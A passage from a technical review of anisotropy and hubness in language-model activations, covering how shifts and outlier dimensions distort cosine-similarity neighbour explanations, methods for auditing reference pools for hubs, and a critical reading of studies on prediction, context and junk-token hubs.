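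Godey and colleagues also found that anisotropy didn't always go with a common shift. In HuBERT and one version of Whisper, layers with a longer mean vector did not reliably have a higher average cosine. This is weak evidence against a shift, because cosine depends on the mean's length relative to the vectors, and a layer can have a longer mean just because its vectors are longer.

**Learning dynamics.** In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation mainly for the third form, variance confined to a few directions. They assume that activations with related meanings lie near a curved surface of low dimension. Close to any point, this surface is almost flat. If an activation lies a small distance *t* from the centre of its neighbourhood, it is displaced by about *t* along the flat directions, but curvature displaces it by only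 about *t*².

The gradient of a weight matrix contains the activation as a factor, so updates along the flat directions are about 1/*t* times as large. The model then depends more on those directions, and later gradients point even more along them. This effect should be strongest for frequent tokens because their vectors stay closest to their own centres. The correlation between a token's log frequency and its vector's average distance from its centre during training was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, but −0.2 and 0.1 in the two EuroBERT models.

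Bernas and colleagues tested the account on ten language models. They found the main directions of variation among activations early in training, then compared the gradient in those directions with the gradient in an equal number of perpendicular ones. The main directions usually had far more gradient per dimension, often more than ten times as much, and the difference was generally smaller late in training. Part of this difference is expected whatever caused the variation, because the activation is a factor in the gradient, so directions in which activations vary a lot tend to have large gradients. The result is therefore consistent with the account but doesn't show that gradients created the anisotropy.

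### What a large common shift does to cosine similarity

Write two activations as *x* = *m* + *x*⊥ and *y* = *m* + *y*⊥, where *x*⊥ and *y*⊥ are their deviations perpendicular to the shift *m*. Any deviation along *m* mainly changes an activation's length, which cosine ignores, so we can leave it out. The dot product is

*x*·*y* = |*m*|² + *x*⊥·*y*⊥

and if the deviations are small compared with *m*, the product of the lengths is about

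|*x*||*y*| ≈ |*m*|² + (|*x*⊥|² + |*y*⊥|²)/2

Dividing the first by the second and keeping only the largest terms gives

cos(*x*, *y*) ≈ 1 − |*x*⊥ − *y*⊥|² / (2|*m*|²)

The shift pushes every cosine towards 1, but it doesn't change their order because |*m*| is the same for every pair. The pool vector with the highest cosine is the one whose deviation is closest to the query's in Euclidean distance. A high average cosine therefore doesn't prove that the neighbour lists are wrong.

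Cosine similarity can track human ratings of sentence similarity even when its average is close to 1. Wagh and Singh compared the two using averaged activations from the language model RoBERTa. The average cosine was 0.984, but the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.65. They also tested different ways of reading out Mamba, another language model. The one with the lowest average cosine (0.9966) had the worst rank correlation, 0.236, while one with an average of 0.9999 had 0.316. All the Mamba correlations were low, but average cosine doesn't explain which were lowest.

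Rosina Fernandez and colleagues tested the speech model more directly by using it to search for neighbours. They took 300 recordings of 30 Spanish words and searched 1,000 sentences for ones containing the same word. In the best layer, 69% of the top five results contained the word, compared with 28% for a standard set of acoustic features. One of the five was always the recording the word came from. The search also worked in the last layers, where the cosines were almost all the same.

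Computers store numbers with limited precision, though, and rounding can erase the small differences that determine the ranking. In the common 16-bit formats, a cosine of 0.9999 rounds to exactly 1. With Mamba's raw states, nearly every pool vector would then tie for first place.

Even with perfect precision, a common shift changes what cosine similarity measures. Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the deviations when there is no shift, but on the distance between them when the shift is large. A large shift therefore gives pool vectors with small deviations the advantage that the previous section described for central points.

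For example, suppose the shift has length 100 and the query's deviation is (3, 0). The pool contains a vector A, whose deviation (9, 0) points in the same direction as the query's, and a vector B, whose deviation (0, 1) is at a right angle to the query's.

| Pool vector | Deviation | Cosine with the shift | Cosine of deviations alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (9, 0) | 0.9982 | **1** |
| B | (0, 1) | **0.9995** | 0 |

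B is nearer to the query than A because it is closer to the centre. The same would be true for a query whose deviation has length 3 in any direction, since B's deviation is always at most 4 from the query's and A's is at least 6. In a pool of activations, B might be a token in a bland context that barely moves the activation from the average, and its label would be returned for many different queries.

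The approximation is accurate only when the deviations are much shorter than the shift *m*. If all deviations are perpendicular to *m*, equally long and otherwise unrelated, an average cosine of 0.99 means they are about a tenth as long as *m*, and the formula works well. At GPT-2's average cosine of 0.6, they are about 0.8 times as long as *m*, and the cosine ranking falls somewhere between a ranking by distance and one by direction.

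### How one outlier dimension can decide a ranking

An outlier dimension distorts the order of neighbours if its value varies between vectors, but not if it is constant. Suppose the query is (2, 1, 20), where the first two coordinates carry the content and the third is the outlier. In the pool, the vector for "clock" has the same content, (2, 1), and the vector for "and" has the opposite content, (−2, −1).

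| Outlier value in each pool vector | Cosine with "clock" | Cosine with "and" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 in both | **1.000** | 0.975 |
| 5 in "clock", 20 in "and" | 0.953 | **0.975** |

In the first row the outlier only compresses the scores, and "clock" still ranks first. In the second row "and" ranks first because it matches the query's outlier value, even though its content is the exact opposite of the query's. If the outlier coordinate responded to position in the text, as some outlier coordinates in GPT-2 and BERT did, the neighbour list would group activations by position, but the labels would appear to show similarity in meaning.

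### Does anisotropy harm the model?

Gao and colleagues thought that this crowding, or degeneration, hurt the model because tokens with similar embeddings are harder to tell apart. They penalized cosine similarity between embeddings and got better results in both language modelling and translation. But Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that this penalty is not enough to prevent degeneration, so it is unclear whether the gains came from reducing it.

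Later work gave reasons to doubt that anisotropy is harmful. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found that anisotropy had only a limited effect on how well sentence representations formed meaningful clusters. Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) controlled isotropy during training and, according to Bernas and colleagues, found that keeping or even increasing anisotropy could improve performance on many tasks.

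*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus and Attieh, 2024) suggests that activations crowd into a few directions because classification conflicts with isotropy. A classifier works best when points with the same label sit close together and far from the rest, while isotropy requires points to spread out in every direction. When Mickus and Attieh adjusted embeddings to improve four classification tasks, clusters became tighter as isotropy fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98.

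Their general conclusion that a set of points can't be isotropic and also have well-defined clusters is too strong. Three tight clusters of equal size at the corners of an equilateral triangle have the same variance in every direction of the plane. The two properties do conflict when there are far fewer clusters than dimensions, as in a classifier with two labels and several hundred dimensions, because *k* tight clusters can spread along at most *k* − 1 directions.

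Mickus and Attieh also point out that the evidence in favour of isotropy comes largely from tasks that rank items by similarity, such as judging word similarity or retrieving documents. A nearest-neighbour explanation also ranks items by similarity, so an activation space can suit the model's own computation and still give poor neighbours by cosine.

Adding the same vector *c* to every unembedding vector can completely change the cosines between them without changing the model's predictions at all. It adds *c*·*h* to every logit, and the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. LogitLens rankings don't change either, because they use the same dot products.

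Coupled Adam shows that the shift can harm cosine similarity much more than it harms a model's loss. In the 125-million-parameter model, removing most of the shift raised the correlation between embedding cosines and human judgements of word similarity from 0.05 to 0.57, while the loss improved by only 2%, from 3.03 to 2.97. In the 2.6-billion-parameter model, the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.67, while the loss fell only from 2.131 to 2.129. When a model of that size was trained on a quarter of the text, the same change made the loss slightly worse.

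Timkey and van Schijndel found a similar result for outlier dimensions when they set single coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity made almost no difference to the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT, so the effect of a dominant coordinate needs to be tested in each model.

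## How to test a reference pool for hubs and uneven geometry

A test for hubs counts how often each pool vector appears in the neighbour lists of many queries. Separate measurements show how unevenly the activations spread across directions.

### Counting neighbours

Let *Q* be the number of queries, *P* the number of vectors in the reference pool and *k* the length of each list.

1. Sample queries from the kind of input that the explanations will cover, at the same layer, and from many different inputs. Patches of one photograph resemble each other, so with 1,000 patches from four photographs, a pool vector that suits one photograph can look like a hub.
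2. Find each query's *k* nearest vectors, using the same similarity as the explanation method. If this takes too long, use fewer queries but keep the whole pool. A random 1% of the pool would leave out any particular hub 99 times in 100.
3. Count N_k for every pool vector, including the zeros.
4. Calculate the statistics below.

| Statistic | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Mean count | μ = *kQ* / *P* |
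| k-skewness | Average over the pool of ((N_k − μ) / σ)³, where σ is the standard deviation of the counts |
| Largest count | Highest N_k in the pool; divided by *Q*, the share of lists that contain that vector |
| Top-10 share | Sum of the ten highest N_k, divided by *kQ* |
| Antihub share | Number of vectors with N_k = 0, divided by *P* |

Radovanović and colleagues used one dataset as both queries and pool, so the mean count equals *k*. The k-skewness formula also works when the queries and pool are separate. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) applies it to labelled items that appear as neighbours of unlabelled ones, averaging over the labelled items.

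In the earlier example of 1,000 queries, 10,000 pool vectors and *k* = 5, the lists have 5,000 places and a vector appears in 0.5 lists on average. If one vector appears in 600 lists, it holds 12% of all places, but a reader would see its label in 60% of the explanations. A vector can take only one place per list, so its share of places can never exceed 1/*k*, or 20% here. An audit that reports only shares of places can therefore make a severe hub look mild. In *Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing* (2021), the worst hub held 7.7% of the places but appeared in 77% of the lists.

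### Comparing the counts with chance

Some pool vectors will have higher counts than others even if every query picks its neighbours at random. Each count then approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, which has a skewness of 1/√μ. When μ is 0.5, the skewness is 1.4 and the expected antihub share, *e*^(−μ), is 61%.

The table compares random lists with two invented pools of the same size. In the first pool, one vector appears in 600 lists, and in the second, 100 vectors appear in 44 lists each. In both, the other vectors fill the remaining places at random.

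| Statistic | Random lists | One vector in 600 lists | 100 vectors in 44 lists each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-skewness | 1.4 | 98 | 9.8 |
| Largest count | about 5 | 600 | 44 |
| Top-10 share | about 0.8% | about 13% | 8.8% |
| Antihub share | 61% | 64% | 93% |

The pool with 100 hubs is arguably in worse shape, since those hubs take 88% of all places and almost no other label can appear. Yet its k-skewness is only a tenth of the other pool's. Cubing the deviations gives most of the weight to the most extreme vector, so k-skewness is good for detecting one or two enormous hubs but poor for measuring how much of the pool is in use. It also can't exceed about √*P*, which is 100 for this pool and 1,000 for a pool of a million, so its values aren't directly comparable between pools of different sizes.

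Some researchers also report the Robin Hood index, the share of places in the neighbour lists that would have to move for every pool vector to have the same count. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) found it less sensitive to outliers than k-skewness, but harder to interpret because its baseline differed between datasets. When the mean count μ is 1 or less, the index equals the antihub share and adds no information beyond it, because only antihubs fall below the mean, each by μ.

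The antihub share is informative only with enough queries. With a pool of a million vectors, 1,000 queries and *k* = 5, at most 5,000 vectors can appear in any list, so the antihub share is at least 99.5% regardless of the geometry. At a mean count of 5, the share expected by chance would fall to 0.7%, but reaching that mean in this pool would take a million queries. With relatively few queries, an audit of a very large pool can therefore find hubs but can't identify antihubs.

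Skewness can also fall below the level expected from random lists. The three-dimensional normal cloud had a skewness of 0.118 at *k* = 5, compared with 0.45 for a Poisson distribution with mean 5. Counts in three dimensions are more even than chance would make them because only a limited number of points can share a nearest neighbour.

### Why fixed thresholds mislead

*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* gives a rule of thumb that a k-skewness above 3 is high, and Nielsen and colleagues also regard 3 as high. But with 1,000 queries, *k* = 5 and 50,000 pool vectors, the mean count is 0.1, and a pool would fail this test even if its neighbours were chosen at random, because random lists then have a skewness of 3.2.

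Fixed thresholds for individual hubs have the same problem. Nielsen and colleagues used 50,000 queries and *k* = 10, and defined a hub as any point with an N_k of at least 100. When the pool is a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the mean N_k is 10, so the threshold is ten times the mean. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, the mean is 3.9 and the same threshold is about 26 times the mean. Hub counts for the two vocabularies are therefore not comparable.

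Expressing the threshold as a multiple of *k* doesn't help. According to *Hubness analysis*, in the documentation for scikit-hubness, a software library for these counts, a point is a hub by default if its count is above 2*k*. That threshold is twice the mean when the queries and the pool are the same dataset, but 20 times the mean in the example with 1,000 queries.

A threshold set at a multiple of the mean count is unreliable when the mean is small. Ten times the mean would be 5 in that example, and random lists typically produce one or two vectors with a count that high. A threshold based on the random baseline is better. With 1,000 queries and 10,000 pool vectors, chance would produce a count of 7 or more in about one audit in a hundred, so any vector with such a count is worth checking. Whether it is an error depends on its label and on the queries that return it.

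### Measuring uneven geometry

Hub counts don't show what causes the hubs. You can check whether uneven geometry contributes by measuring it separately in a random sample of query activations and a random sample of pool activations, because the two may have different means.

Two common measurements look for a shared offset:

- Mean random-pair cosine: the average cosine from the previous section, calculated over *N* random pairs.
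- Mean-norm ratio: divide the length of the average activation by the average length of the activations.

The cosine and the ratio are both near 0 when activations spread evenly around the origin and near 1 when they all point the same way. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) calculates both for every layer of three code models. In CodeLlama, the cosine ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 and the ratio from 0.85 to 0.99.

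The ratio and the mean cosine give nearly the same information unless a few activations are extremely long. If all activations have the same length, the mean cosine is the square of the ratio, so a ratio of 0.85 gives a mean cosine of 0.72, which is close to the lowest cosine in CodeLlama. But if 1% of activations share a direction and are 1,000 times as long as the rest, and the rest point evenly in all directions, the ratio is 0.91 and the mean cosine is only 0.0001. A high ratio with a low mean cosine is therefore a reason to look at the longest activations.

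A thousand random pairs are enough to estimate the mean cosine. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error of a mean over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) got much lower values than earlier studies and suggested that those studies had sampled too few pairs, sometimes only 1,000, but sampling error this small is unlikely to explain the difference.

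Other measurements describe how variance spreads over directions. For activations with *d* coordinates, principal component analysis gives the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along *d* perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. One summary is the smallest number of components, *m*, for which λ₁ + … + λₘ is at least 98% of the total variance. If the variance is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, *m* is 980.

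IsoScore, which Rudman and colleagues introduced, summarises the same variances in a single number between 0 and 1. Their algorithm has several steps, but it simplifies to

*D* = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

IsoScore = (*D* − 1) / (*d* − 1)

*D* is an effective number of dimensions. If *m* directions have equal variance and the others have none, *D* equals *m*. IsoScore is 0 when all the variance lies along one line and 1 when it is spread evenly.

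These two summaries can give very different results. Suppose one direction out of 1,000 has a variance of 1,000 and the others have a variance of 1 each. The first direction holds half of the total variance, so it will strongly affect most cosines. Reaching 98% of the variance still takes 961 components, which makes the variance look almost evenly spread. But *D* is only 4, which gives an IsoScore of 0.003. The 98% count is better for detecting that most directions have almost no variance, while IsoScore is better for detecting that a few directions dominate.

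Both measures need enough activations. With *n* sampled activations, 1/*D* comes out too large by about 1/*n* for normal data. A perfectly even cloud in 4,000 dimensions would get an IsoScore of about 0.5 from a sample of 4,000. The error is small when *D* is far below *n*, as it often is for language models. Rudman and colleagues found IsoScores below 0.18 in all four language models they tested.

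| Measure | Common shift | Coordinate with a large, steady value | Coordinate that varies widely around zero | Variance confined to a few mixed directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean random-pair cosine | Detects | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Mean-norm ratio | Detects | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Components for 98% of variance | Misses | Misses | Detects only if it holds nearly all the variance | Detects |
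| IsoScore | Misses | Misses | Detects | Detects |

Listing the mean and variance of each coordinate takes almost no computation and shows whether a dominant direction is a single coordinate or a mixture of many. None of the measures in the table show this.

An audit needs at least one measure of the mean's shift from the origin and one of the variances. Rudman and colleagues argue that mean cosine doesn't measure isotropy, because isotropy is a property of the variances and shouldn't depend on the mean. This is a fair point about the definition, but the mean still affects cosine comparisons between uncentred activations.

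Mean cosine similarity and IsoScore can change independently, as Meyer and Buys (2026) found in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*. They continued training nine language models on text in African languages, and in one version they added a penalty for high cosine similarity between activations. In the final layer of Qwen3 8B, the mean cosine fell by 0.69 while the IsoScore stayed the same to three decimal places. A researcher would have reported a large improvement in geometry from the cosine alone, but none from IsoScore alone.

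Intrinsic dimension is not a substitute for measuring uneven geometry, although it predicted hubs well in the datasets of Radovanović and colleagues. Rudman and colleagues estimated it for three two-dimensional clouds of points, in which one direction had 1, 3 and 75 times the variance of the other. The estimate was 2.0 for all three, even though the last cloud is almost a line.

### Why mean cosine is uninformative after centering

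Subtracting the mean is the usual first correction for a common shift. Recalculating the mean cosine afterwards is not a useful check, because it will be close to zero for almost any data once the mean has been subtracted.

Take *K* vectors and subtract their mean from each. The centred vectors *v*₁, …, *v*_K add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. Expanding it gives

0 = Σ|*v*ᵢ|² + Σ *v*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ

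where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different vectors. If every centred vector has length *r*, the first sum is *Kr*², so the *K*(*K* − 1) dot products must add up to −*Kr*². Dividing by their number and by *r*² gives a mean cosine of exactly −1/(*K* − 1), whatever the arrangement.

Four vectors are enough to check this. If two point east and two point west, two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the mean cosine is −1/3. If the four point north, east, south and west, four pairs have a cosine of 0 and two have a cosine of −1, so the mean is again −1/3, even though the first set lies on a line and the second spreads evenly over the plane. With 10,000 vectors, the mean cosine is about −0.0001. These values are inexact if the vectors differ in length or were centred using the mean of a different sample.

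*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) uses the identity to retract a finding from an earlier version of the paper. That version reported a mean cosine of about −0.10 among the centres of ten word categories and presented this as evidence that the model had learned to space them evenly. However, the identity gives a mean cosine of −0.111 for any ten centred vectors of equal length, and random groupings scored as well or better.

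It also weakens a result from the previous section, that word embeddings are almost perfectly isotropic once their mean is subtracted. Rudman and colleagues object that Biś and colleagues measured isotropy with the partition score, which is close to 1 whenever the mean is zero. The result still supports the claim that the embeddings share a large common shift, but not that they are evenly spread once that shift is removed.

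The spread of the cosines is still informative after centering. If the activations have similar lengths, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 1/√*D*, so a value far above 1/√*d* means that a few directions dominate. Centering doesn't change IsoScore or the 98% count, so they can't show whether it had any effect.

A direct way to test whether the shift matters is to rebuild the neighbour lists with centred vectors and calculate the average share of neighbours that appear in both versions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) made a similar comparison in 21 language models, using a score for neighbourhood structure across languages. Centring changed the highest score in each model by at most 0.010 for activations of individual tokens, but by up to 0.127 for averages over whole sentences, with the largest changes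 in the most anisotropic models. The difference probably arises because averaging cancels much of what distinguishes the tokens but leaves the shift intact. A summary score can stay the same while individual lists change, so an audit of explanations should compare the lists themselves.

Abrahao also recommends comparing real activations with random normal points that have the same covariance, which is a stricter baseline than random shuffling. In one of Abrahao's tests, a clustering algorithm produced groups of real activations that were 20 to 31 times tighter than shuffled groups. Matched random points with no linguistic content produced groups that were 12 to 25 times tighter, so the tightness of the real groups was weaker evidence of learned categories than the comparison with shuffling suggested.

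The same control would be useful for hubs. It would use one random cloud with the mean and covariance of the pool and another with those of the queries, with neighbours counted as before. If the k-skewness is about as high as in the real data, the mean and covariance are enough to explain the real skewness. If the real pool has much stronger hubs, the excess must come from something else, such as clusters, duplicates or a few odd vectors.

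### What changes the results

A longer neighbour list (a larger *k*) raises the mean count and so lowers the skewness expected by chance. In the example with 1,000 queries, raising *k* from 5 to 20 lowers that skewness from 1.4 to 0.7. The most relevant *k* is the number of labels users see, but testing a second value shows whether the conclusion depends on *k*.

Hubs and geometry both need measuring at every layer the explanations use. Meyer and Buys compared 30 languages in Llama 3.1 8B and found that, in the final layer, languages with less training data had higher cosines and lower IsoScores. A quarter of the way through the model, the amount of training data correlated just as strongly with cosine (a rank correlation of −0.93), but only weakly with IsoScore, and with the opposite sign from the final layer. If the pool mixes several layers, as in LatentLens, counting the neighbours from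 each layer will show whether one layer supplies most of them.

Adding vectors to the pool lowers the mean count, *kQ*/*P*, unless the number of queries grows in proportion, so before-and-after comparisons should keep this ratio fixed. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) point out in *GICDM* that deleting hubs may not remove the problem, because in normally distributed data the next most central points become hubs. The counts therefore have to be repeated after any deletion.

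Near-identical pool vectors can hide a hub by dividing its count. If 20 stored versions of "the" each appear in 30 different lists, none of them stands out much, but a reader sees "the" in 600 explanations. Counting labels as well as vectors, with each label counted once per list, reveals these hubs. A query that is also in the pool causes a different error, because it is its own nearest neighbour. Unless the search excludes these matches, every pool vector that is also a query has a count of at least 1, so antihubs among them seem to disappear.

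When many pool vectors tie for the same score, the search program has to choose among them, and it may choose the same ones every time. This probably happened when Nielsen and colleagues compared 50,000 pieces of text in Llama using dot products converted to probabilities. Each text had a probability close to 1 with itself and close to 0 with all the others, and nine texts appeared in nearly all 50,000 neighbour lists. The paper gives a k-skewness of 2.51 for one of these comparisons, which can't be right, since nine points in every list would give about 75.

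Rounding can also produce ties, as with Mamba's raw states, so the scores should be calculated in at least 32-bit precision. A simple check is to store the pool in a different order and repeat the count. If different vectors are now hubs, the hubs came from ties.

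## When a hub is an error and when it is a sensible answer

Counting neighbours shows which labels appear unusually often, but not whether they are wrong. A language model often ranks a frequent token such as "the" among its most likely next tokens, which makes the token a prediction hub. A nuisance hub is a label that appears as a neighbour of queries it has no meaningful relation to.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for both in five language models: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They took 50,000 contexts of 20 words each from each of three collections: Bookcorpus (novels), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) and Pile10k (a mixture that includes code and scientific papers). With *k* = 10 and a hub defined as any point in at least 100 lists, they compared:

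- each context with the possible next tokens, ranked by the probability the model gives them
- contexts with each other, using the final layer's activation at the last token
- vocabulary tokens with each other, using their unembedding vectors

### Frequent tokens among the model's predictions

When the neighbours were next tokens, k-skewness was between 41 and 90 for every model and collection, whereas random lists would give less than 1. Pythia had 540 hubs on Pile10k, about 1% of its vocabulary, and they filled 65% of the places in the neighbour lists. The largest hub overall appeared in 39% of Llama's lists for Bookcorpus.

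These figures would be alarming in most neighbour searches, but here the top hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break. Hubs that were more frequent in the collection the contexts came from tended to have higher counts, with a rank correlation between 0.63 and 0.79.

Nielsen and colleagues also argue that the hubs adapt to the text. For Pythia's predictions on Pile10k, the correlation was 0.71 with token frequencies from Pile10k but only 0.25 with frequencies from Bookcorpus. This difference is partly due to formatting, because Bookcorpus is all in lower case and so "The" has a frequency of zero there. Frequencies from Pythia's own training data gave a correlation of 0.70. The difference between Pile10k and training frequencies was larger for OLMo (0.74 against 0.66), so the hubs probably do shift with the text, but less than the comparison with Bookcorpus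 suggests.

When Pythia's top prediction for a Pile10k context was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other predictions. Hub predictions were more accurate for every model and collection, by between 5 and 11 percentage points. Frequent tokens are easier to guess, so this isn't strong evidence by itself. A better baseline is to guess the same token every time, regardless of context. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that the ten most common tokens together make up about a quarter of English Wikipedia, so such a guess would be right less than 25% of the time. Pythia's hub predictions on WikiText-103 were right 38% of the time, so the model must be using the context to decide when to predict a hub. These figures cover only the top prediction, so a hub in eighth place may still be a poor candidate for its context.

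K-skewness, the usual measure of hubness, is a poor guide to the quality of hubs. On Bookcorpus, it only fell from 54.6 after 512 steps of Pythia's training to 52.7 at the end, after 143,000 steps. Over the same period, the hubs became much more sensible, with the correlation between hub counts and token frequency rising from 0.39 to 0.72.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found part of the mechanism. In Pythia-12b, 36 of the 5,120 coordinates of the final activation take extreme values for at least half of all inputs. Setting these 36 to zero cut the model's accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When the researchers kept only those 36, the model predicted 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 contexts. The 36 coordinates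 push the model towards frequent tokens, but the other coordinates can outweigh that push when a rarer word fits better.

Five of the eight models they tested behaved like this. OPT-13b and Gemma-9b lost almost no accuracy, and Stable-12b lost a lot but predicted fewer different tokens instead of more. In the five, deleting outlier dimensions would remove something the model uses, even if those dimensions also distort cosine similarity. In GPT-2 and XLNet, by contrast, Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the dominant dimensions barely changed the predictions.

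### What the theorem about probabilities leaves open

Nielsen and colleagues also prove that next-token predictions escape the concentration of distances, the usual cause of nuisance hubs. They define the distance between a context *x* and a token *y* as 1 − *p*(*y*|*x*), so likely tokens are close. With a vocabulary of *v* tokens, the probabilities add up to 1, which makes the average distance 1 − 1/*v* for any model. The variance of the distances is the average over contexts of

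(1/*v*) Σ (*p*ⱼ − 1/*v*)²

where *p*ⱼ is the probability of token *j*. This is zero only if every token is equally likely. The ratio of variance to squared mean therefore can't go to zero as the number of dimensions grows, unless the predictions become uniform in every context. By the result of Durrant and Kabán, the distances then don't concentrate. Real predictions are far from uniform, so the condition is easy to meet.

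The proof is correct, but it shows less about hubs than it may seem to, because it keeps the vocabulary fixed while the dimension grows. With a large vocabulary, the ratio is tiny even before the dimension grows. The squared probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the ratio is at most 1/(*v* − 1). For 50,000 tokens that is 0.00002, compared with 0.0017 for the 300-dimensional normal cloud, which had severe hubs. It is this small because almost every token has a probability near 0 and hence a distance near 1. The few likely tokens still stand out, since a token with a probability of 0.4 has a distance of 0.6.

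Neighbour lists depend only on how the tokens are ranked. Ranking by probability and ranking by raw logit give the same ten tokens for every context, although the two sets of distances can be spread very differently. The spread of the probabilities therefore can't determine which tokens become hubs.

The theorem also doesn't show that any hubs are harmless. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out only hubs caused by concentration. For example, if a model ignored its input and always gave "the" a probability of 50%, "and" 20%, and so on, its distances wouldn't concentrate, but the same ten tokens would fill every list. The argument that prediction hubs are sensible therefore depends on the frequency and accuracy results.

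### Hubs among contexts

Comparing contexts with each other by Euclidean distance gave smaller hubs. The largest, in Mistral, appeared in 2,723 of 50,000 lists, or about 5%. OLMo's largest hub appeared in 239. Even a count of 100 would almost never occur by chance, so these are real hubs, but most readers would need to see hundreds of lists before noticing one.

The evidence that they are nuisance hubs is a handful of examples. One of Pythia's hubs is part of a citation about packing boxes in two and three dimensions. The contexts that list it as a neighbour include a passage about a former communication student and another about an eviction from land that was then handed to the church. Several of the top hubs in OPT and Mistral are garbled text, such as "He loads prepare a heavy energy for page".

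These pairs are clearly unrelated in topic, but the model uses the final activation mainly to predict the next token, and some of the paired texts need the same kind of word next. One OLMo hub breaks off after "The". Three contexts that have it as a neighbour break off after "for some", "know the" and "the huge", where a noun or an adjective is also due. The hub is a bad match for topic but possibly a decent one for the kind of word that comes next. Nielsen and colleagues didn't score the neighbours on either criterion.

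They also compared contexts using dot products converted to probabilities. In this comparison, tied scores are probably why nine texts appear in nearly all of Llama's lists, and the published figures support that explanation. OPT, Llama and three early checkpoints of Pythia all have nine hubs with the same average count, 49,996.44, and the same variance, 44.25, on both WikiText-103 and Bookcorpus. These numbers fit seven texts that appear in every list and two that are each missing from 16. Different models reading different texts would not agree so exactly unless the counts came from the order in which the program picks among tied scores.

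Some k-skewness values in the same results also appear to be misplaced. Mistral's value under normalised distance is 70.69 for all three collections, which is exactly the value that would result if the same ten texts appeared in every list, but its largest count under that distance was only 596. The hub counts are therefore safer to rely on than the skewness values.

### Junk tokens as hubs

Comparing vocabulary tokens with each other gave the largest nuisance hubs. The table shows results for Euclidean distance with and without first scaling every vector to length 1. With scaling, Euclidean distance ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity.

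| Model | Hubs, Euclidean | Largest count, Euclidean | Hubs, normalised | Largest count, normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 219 | 7,010 | 213 | 480 |
| OLMo | 182 | 16,758 | 2 | 153 |
| OPT | 121 | 49,567 | 131 | 17,868 |
| Mistral | 92 | 15,492 | 42 | 5,908 |
| Llama | 154 | 75,630 | 157 | 9,633 |

Llama's largest hub appears in the nearest-neighbour lists of about 59% of its vocabulary, and OPT's appears in nearly all of OPT's lists. The hubs are mostly junk tokens. OPT's top hubs include its padding token and a placeholder named "madeupword0000". Pythia's are line breaks followed by long runs of spaces, and OLMo's are fragments such as "glimp" and "taxp". Under Euclidean distance, the correlation between the number of lists a hub appears in and its frequency was between −0.45 and 0.05, and most of Pythia's hubs never occurred in Pile10k.

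EmbeddingLens may have the same problem, since it also ranks vocabulary vectors by cosine. But the results don't apply to it directly, because Nielsen and colleagues used tokens rather than activations as queries and took their vectors from the unembedding matrix.

Concentration of distances may not explain all of these hubs. In Pythia and OPT, there was a gap between zero and the smallest distance between tokens, which Nielsen and colleagues treat as a sign of concentration. In OLMo, Mistral and Llama, there was no such gap, but hubs still appeared. However, the gap is a weak test of concentration, because a few pairs of nearly identical vectors can close it even if all the other distances are almost equal.

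Under-trained tokens could account for both the near-zero distances and the hubs. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually build a model's vocabulary separately from training the model, using a smaller dataset, so some tokens rarely or never appear in its training text. "Glimp" is probably an example, since the tokenizer would normally use a token for the whole word "glimpse". Such tokens can have very similar vectors. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchHunter, an earlier method that finds them by searching for dense clusters of embeddings.

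A dense cluster alone wouldn't put a token in 75,630 lists, because most of the tokens whose lists include it must be ordinary ones outside the cluster. The hub also has to be near the middle of the vocabulary. This could happen if training barely moved the vectors of rare tokens from their small starting values while those of common tokens grew longer. OLMo's results fit this account, since scaling all vectors to the same length removed 180 of its 182 hubs. OPT's results fit less well. Its largest hub still appeared in 17,868 lists after scaling, so the directions of its vectors must contribute too.

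The number of hubs in Pythia's vocabulary changes during training while the number of dimensions stays fixed, which also suggests that the hubs depend on what the model learns. Under normalised distance, the vocabulary had no hubs at step 16,000, 8 at step 64,000 and 213 at the end of training. Under Euclidean distance, it already had 849 at step 512.

No one has yet shown that the hubs and the under-trained tokens are the same tokens. Nielsen and colleagues compared the junk hubs with frequencies in their three test collections, where text cleaning alone may explain a count of zero. The training data of Pythia and OLMo are public, and the same researchers had already counted token frequencies in them to study prediction hubs. Comparing the junk hubs with those counts would test the link directly.

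### Advice to reduce hubness

In the preprint of the paper, Nielsen and colleagues recommend comparing contexts or vocabulary items only when also using hubness reduction methods, which adjust the neighbour ranking to make hubs less common. They did not test any such method in their experiments. The published abstract is more cautious and advises mitigation "if relevant".

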